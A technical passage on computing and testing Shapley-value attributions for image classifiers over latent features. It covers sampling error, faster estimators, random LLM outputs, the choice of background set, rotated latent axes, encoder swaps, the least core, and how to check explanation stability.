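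Only the last row can reflect the classifier's behaviour, because the other three use the same classifier and photograph in both runs.

### How many queries a score needs

Eight latent features form 2⁸ = 256 coalitions. Scoring each one with 100 background pictures takes about 25,600 queries and produces exact Shapley values for that background set, so repeating the calculation gives the same values.

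Sampling can take less computation, but it adds random error. Each sample is one marginal contribution, calculated for a random coalition and a random background picture. If these contributions have a standard deviation of s, the average of m independent samples has a standard error of s/√m. With s = 0.2, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.02 and 10,000 give 0.002, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many queries.

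A standard error of 0.02 is too large to rank features with similar scores. Suppose the smile's true score is 0.08 and age's is 0.06. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, age will rank ahead of the smile about 24% of the time with 100 samples per feature. With 10,000 samples per feature, this almost never happens.

The exact calculation also contains an error that reruns don't reveal. Because Shapley values are linear, the result is the average of 100 Shapley values, one for each background picture. If these have a standard deviation of 0.12, their average has a standard error of 0.012. A second independent sample of 100 pictures from the same population would give a score with the same standard error, so the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 0.017. The explainer can estimate this error without further queries.

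The same 25,600 queries are enough for 3,200 random orderings, each with a new background picture. Each ordering takes eight queries, since the full coalition always has the same score. With s = 0.2, the standard error falls to 0.0035. Sampling many pictures is better than enumerating every coalition for a few, unless the user wants a comparison with those specific 100 people.

*Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) measures sampling noise by explaining each input 20 times with Kernel SHAP and comparing the lists of features using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of four features that share three have a coefficient of 3/5, or 0.6. The coefficient treats a swap between features with scores of 0.051 and 0.049 like any other swap, so users should also look at the standard errors. Fixing the random seed would raise the coefficient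 to 1, but the sampling error would remain.

### Estimators that use fewer queries

Much of the recent progress comes from a simple property of the Shapley formula. A coalition S without feature i and its complement Sᶜ, which contains all the other features, have the same weight. The formula can therefore be written as

φ(i) = Σ weight(S) × [v(Sᶜ) − v(S)], summing over every coalition S that does not contain i

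Raising v(S) and v(Sᶜ) by the same amount leaves the Shapley values unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) splits the value function into an odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)]/2, and only the odd part affects the Shapley values. The paper uses this to explain why the common shortcut of querying each sampled coalition together with its complement works so well. In a regression, these pairs separate the two parts, so the even part no longer interferes.

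Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the most important combinations of features, then fits a regression to only the odd part. They compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 evaluations of v(S) per feature, each for one coalition. On a language task with 14 features, permutation sampling had about 13 times the squared error of OddSHAP. Because its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, permutation sampling would need about 13 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP's error. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR, a 2025 method that corrects the errors of a tree-based model, was slightly more accurate on the language task and on an image task with 16 features.

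These estimators do not use earlier scores to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the score of every untested coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This takes few evaluations but a lot of computation, up to 23 hours for a run of 2,048 evaluations.

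*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made this approach 233 to 1,634 times faster, partly by modelling only the odd part. On tasks with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest overall error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, although other estimators did better on some of the smaller tasks. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Choosing the coalitions still takes time, so the method is worthwhile only if an evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more.

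Attribution with a decoder easily meets this condition. At the 12 faces per second that Bender and Morik reported for their decoder, generating 100 mixed faces for one coalition takes more than eight seconds. However, none of the tasks used latent features, and with eight features an explainer can enumerate all the coalitions. The new estimators would be more useful for a longer list, such as the 39 CelebA attributes that Latent SHAP scores (all 40 except "attractive"). The estimators reduce only the error from sampling coalitions, so a small background set would still limit accuracy.

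A fair comparison of estimators should count model evaluations instead of samples. In an example with ten features, *Shapley Values* reports that paired permutation sampling varied less than paired Kernel SHAP for the same number of samples. But each permutation sample took 20 evaluations, while each Kernel SHAP sample took two. Kernel SHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations.

Explainers can also avoid evaluating the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) does this for Kernel SHAP. The method was about as accurate as an existing one in *shapr*, but it lets users estimate each score's variance with standard formulas for samples from a finite population. They can then tell whether the gap between two concepts' scores is larger than the noise.

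### Random answers from the model

The calculations so far assume that the model always returns the same score for the same input. Language models often sample their words at random, so v(S) can differ each time the explainer queries the same coalition. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values when the features are parts of a prompt.

Efficiency is the first Shapley property to fail when repeated queries of the same coalition return different scores. With two features, the score of the coalition containing only the first has a weight of +1/2 in the first feature's Shapley value and −1/2 in the second's. These two terms normally cancel when the attributions are added. If the explainer queries the model separately for each term and gets 0.6 and then 0.4, the sum is 0.1 too high.

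Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores the axioms and reduces the number of model calls from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features. But Naudot and colleagues warn that it makes the model look less random than it is. Suppose a model ignores a patient's hair colour, one of three features in the prompt, and its score for any prompt varies with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one stored answer per coalition, hair colour's Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so hair colour can easily receive an attribution of 0.07 even though the model ignores it and the attributions add up perfectly.

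Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise, but Naudot and colleagues point out that it doesn't restore efficiency if the explainer still draws new answers for each term. Storing the averages solves both problems. With 25 answers for each of the eight coalitions, which takes 200 calls, hair colour's standard deviation falls to about 0.015 and the attributions add up exactly.

They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini suggested a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. They scored each coalition of symptoms by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. Shapley values from stored answers stayed close to those from fresh answers, while removing one symptom at a time gave less consistent results. But the fresh answers were themselves random, so some of the disagreement came from noise in the reference.

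### A different background set

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that larger background sets gave steadier SHAP values and rankings. It recommends a trial with about 100 background examples to estimate the computing time, then using as many as possible, perhaps even the whole training set. The study used only one data set and one model, but sampling theory also predicts that larger sets give steadier results. Latent SHAP's "high cheekbones" score shrank as the background set grew, which may be an example of this effect.

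Drawing the background set from a different population changes the attributions, and a larger sample can't remove that change. Suppose a classifier adds 0.20 to its score for any smiling face, and smiling doesn't interact with other features. Under independent replacement, the smile's attribution is 0.20 times the share of the background set that isn't smiling. It is 0.10 if half the people smile, but only 0.02 for holiday photographs in which 90% do.

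Both scores are correct, and the classifier responds to a smile in the same way in both. The first compares the photograph with a background set in which half the people are smiling, and the second with one in which nearly everyone is. A developer who wanted a concept to look unimportant could choose a background set in which almost everyone has it. An audit should therefore specify the background population in advance and use the same pictures for every classifier it compares. Using the same pictures also cancels part of the sampling error in the comparison.

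### Rotating the latent features

The choice of latent features can change an explanation even without sampling error or a reconstruction gap. Suppose there are two latent features, z₁ for smiling and z₂ for age, and a classifier outputs f = z₁. If a photograph has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and both baselines are 0, smiling gets an attribution of 1 and age gets 0.

Another encoder might describe the same faces with axes rotated by 45 degrees:

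u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

In these coordinates, the same classifier is f = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and the photograph has u₁ = 1/√2 and u₂ = −1/√2. Restoring either coordinate from 0 raises the output by 0.5, whichever is restored first, so each has an attribution of 0.5.

The axioms require both answers. In the original coordinates, z₂ never affects the output, so its score must be 0 by the dummy axiom. In the rotated coordinates, u₁ and u₂ contribute equally to every coalition, so their scores must be equal by symmetry. Rotating by an angle θ gives attributions of cos²θ and sin²θ, so the first feature's share can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on θ. No axiom relates the attributions in one coordinate system to those in another.

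Both explanations describe the classifier correctly, but the second would be much less helpful to a user. The feature u₁ increases when a person smiles more or looks older, and few people have a word for that combination. If someone labelled it "age" after looking at a few decoded faces, the explanation would give age half the credit for a decision that doesn't depend on it.

The rotation doesn't change the score of the two features as a group. If the explainer always restores them together, the group gets 1 in either coordinate system, because the decoded faces are the same. The group score also stays the same for more complicated classifiers. Someone who suspects that an encoder has mixed certain features can therefore score them as a group, though in this example the score won't separate the effect of the smile from that of age.

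### Whether data can determine the axes

Training an encoder on more photographs doesn't guarantee that it will find the original axes. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same faces. The original and rotated models therefore fit any collection of unlabelled photographs equally well.

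Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of independent, continuous latent features, there are infinitely many ways to mix every feature with every other without changing the distribution of the features or the images. Unlabelled data alone therefore can't identify the right features. Choosing them requires further assumptions, including those built into the network and its training.

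Encoders can still find good axes without contradicting the theorem. The unsupervised encoder that de Mijolla and colleagues used for synthetic shapes separated size from position, although they had to rotate its position features themselves.

Weak supervision supplies some of the missing information without requiring a full set of labels. For example, the training data might be pairs of photographs that differ only in the smile. Within each pair, only z₁ changes in the original coordinates, while both features change in the rotated ones. Training that favours changes in as few features as possible would therefore rule out the rotation. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues showed that, under suitable assumptions, it is enough to know how many properties changed in each pair, without knowing which ones.

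This is a good answer to the theorem if suitable pairs exist. Two video frames can show the same person with and without a smile, but the person's age and gender stay the same, so a data set of only such pairs provides no way to separate age from gender. Labels for these attributes would determine the axes, but the explanation would then depend on how people assigned the labels.

### Swapping the encoder

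Hide and Seek uses an encoder to choose the photographs for each concept and the patches to hide, so its scores depend on the encoder even though it doesn't decode faces. Tokas and colleagues tried four encoders on the same CelebA classifier and on a classifier of everyday scenes. The table shows the correlation between Hide and Seek's scores and the reference scores from masking, using the best preprocessing for each encoder.

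| Encoder | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.633 | 0.318 |
| Perception | 0.573 | 0.245 |
| CLIP | 0.409 | 0.331 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.354 | 0.197 |

The 0.633 figure comes from a summary, while the detailed results for SigLIP reach at most 0.615. Either way, changing the encoder mattered far more than rewording the prompt, which moved SigLIP's correlation on CelebA only between 0.605 and 0.634. No encoder was clearly best on both data sets, and preprocessing that helped one could harm another. Making the concept vectors perpendicular raised SigLIP's correlation on CelebA from 0.526 to 0.615 but lowered CLIP's from 0.371 to 0.237.

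These numbers measure each encoder's agreement with the reference, not agreement between encoders. If one ranking has a correlation of 0.633 with the reference and another has 0.354, the correlation between the two could be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.95, so the encoders might produce almost the same ranking or partly opposite ones. Comparing their attribution scores directly would measure how much they agree, without requiring any reference masks.

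Tokas and colleagues argue that Hide and Seek avoids an instability in methods such as TCAV, whose concept vectors change when the user chooses different example images. They expect stable scores because Hide and Seek records only the change in the classifier's output. But that output depends on which patches the method hides, and the concept vector selects those patches. If two encoders outline a smile differently, for example, the classifier will receive different images, and the scores may differ.

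### Slightly different photographs

Saving a photograph at a lower quality or brightening it slightly can change its explanation, and this isn't always a defect. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 if a smile's strength exceeds 0.50 and 0.30 otherwise, and its average output over the background set is 0.60. With the smile as the only feature, a photograph with a strength of 0.51 gets an attribution of 0.30, and one with 0.49 gets −0.30. The attribution changes sharply because the classifier's output does, and an explanation that smoothed out the change would hide this.

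A similar jump could come from the encoder. Brightening the photograph might lower the encoder's smile reading from 0.51 to 0.49 while the classifier returns 0.90 both times. An explainer that uses a decoder would then generate a face with a weaker smile and report the classifier's response to that face. Comparing the classifier's scores for the two original photographs would show that the jump didn't come from the classifier.

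Even if those two scores match, the attributions can differ for a good reason, because the classifier may respond differently once some features have been replaced. A Shapley value averages differences between coalition scores, so an attribution can change by more than 0.02 only if at least one coalition's score changes by more than 0.01. The explainer can find that coalition and check whether its decoded images look different.

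An explanation can also stay the same when it should change. An adversarial alteration might switch a classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", but an autoencoder could discard the alteration as meaningless detail. The latent features, decoded images and attributions would then be the same before and after the alteration. The reconstruction gap would reveal this, since the classifier would give the altered photograph and its reconstruction very different scores. The Fourier transform avoids the problem because its inverse is exact.

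### The least core

Game theory uses "stability" in another sense, which leads to an alternative to Shapley values. An allocation is stable if no coalition receives less in total than it can produce on its own. It isn't always possible to satisfy every coalition, so the least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. If x(S) is the total attribution of the features in S and v is measured relative to the reference score, the allocation must satisfy

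x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

with the smallest possible ε that is not negative.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the least core to handle features that help a classifier when little else is visible but hurt it in the complete image. Suppose a flagpole classifier scores 0 for an empty image or a flag alone, 0.20 for either the pole or the rope alone, and 0.90 for both. Adding the flag to the pole or the rope raises the score to 0.50, but adding it to both lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80. The flag's Shapley value is 0.07, because the flag helps more in the partial images than it hurts in the full one. In the least core, ε is 0.10, the flag gets 0, and the pole and rope get 0.40 each.

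The pole and rope together must receive at least 0.90 − ε, so the flag can get only what remains of the 0.80, which is at most ε − 0.10. In general, a harmful feature's attribution can't exceed its effect on the complete image by more than ε, however helpful it is elsewhere.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs, using patches as features. They selected 354 regions that raised a ResNet-50's score when little else was visible but lowered it when much of the image was visible. Shapley values gave these regions an average of 2.34 in the classifier's raw score units, while the least core gave them 1.26. The least core gave randomly placed regions slightly more than Shapley values did (0.84 compared with 0.61), so it doesn't simply shrink every score.

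This is convincing evidence that the two methods treat such regions differently, but it doesn't make Shapley values wrong, because a region that helps in most partial images should have a positive average contribution. The selection also favoured regions with the pattern that the theory links to a gap, so the results don't show how common such regions are.

The least core is less likely to give the same answer twice, because many allocations can satisfy its conditions. In the earlier example of a young, smiling man with glasses, the smile can get anything from 0.20 to 0.50, age gets the rest of the 0.60, and the glasses get 0. The explainer needs another rule to choose one allocation. Choosing the one with the smallest sum of squares gives the smile and age 0.30 each. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), as summarised by Nagarajan and colleagues, found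 that this choice can matter in practice, and that sampling coalitions can make harmful features harder to detect.

With 64 patches, there are far too many coalitions to check, so sampling is unavoidable. A short list of latent features avoids this. Eight features have only 256 coalitions, and the scores that give exact Shapley values also give the exact least core, with no further queries. But the least core depends on the coordinates as much as Shapley values do. For f = z₁, both give 1 and 0 before the rotation and 0.5 and 0.5 after it.

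### A perfectly stable explanation

An explainer can pass every test of stability and still be useless. Suppose it gives every concept a score of 0.10 for every photograph. Its scores wouldn't change with the random seed, the background set, the encoder or the brightness of the picture, but they would also be the same for a classifier that responds only to smiles and one that responds only to glasses.

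The efficiency axiom rules out this explanation but not a slightly less obvious one. An explainer could subtract the reference score from the photograph's score and divide the result equally among the concepts. In the example of the man with glasses, the smile, age and glasses would each get 0.20. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and it needs very few queries. It fails only the dummy axiom, because it gives credit to the glasses, which don't affect the classifier's score.

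Milder versions of this problem can make a poor estimator look good. Suppose an unbiased estimator gives the smile an average score of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. Halving all its results cuts the standard error to 0.01, so repeated runs agree more closely, but it also lowers the average to 0.04 and raises the root-mean-square error from 0.02 to 0.04. Latent SHAP's printed weights could have a similar effect because they pull every estimate towards the same average.

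A stability test therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the explanation should change. With query access, the explainer can build a second classifier by covering the mouth in every image before passing it to the original one. Lipstick can't affect the second classifier, so lipstick's score should fall to 0. If it stays at 0.10, as it would under the constant explanation, the score doesn't describe the classifier. If a method with a decoder gives lipstick a smaller score that is still clearly above the sampling error, the decoder must be changing something outside the mouth when it adds lipstick.
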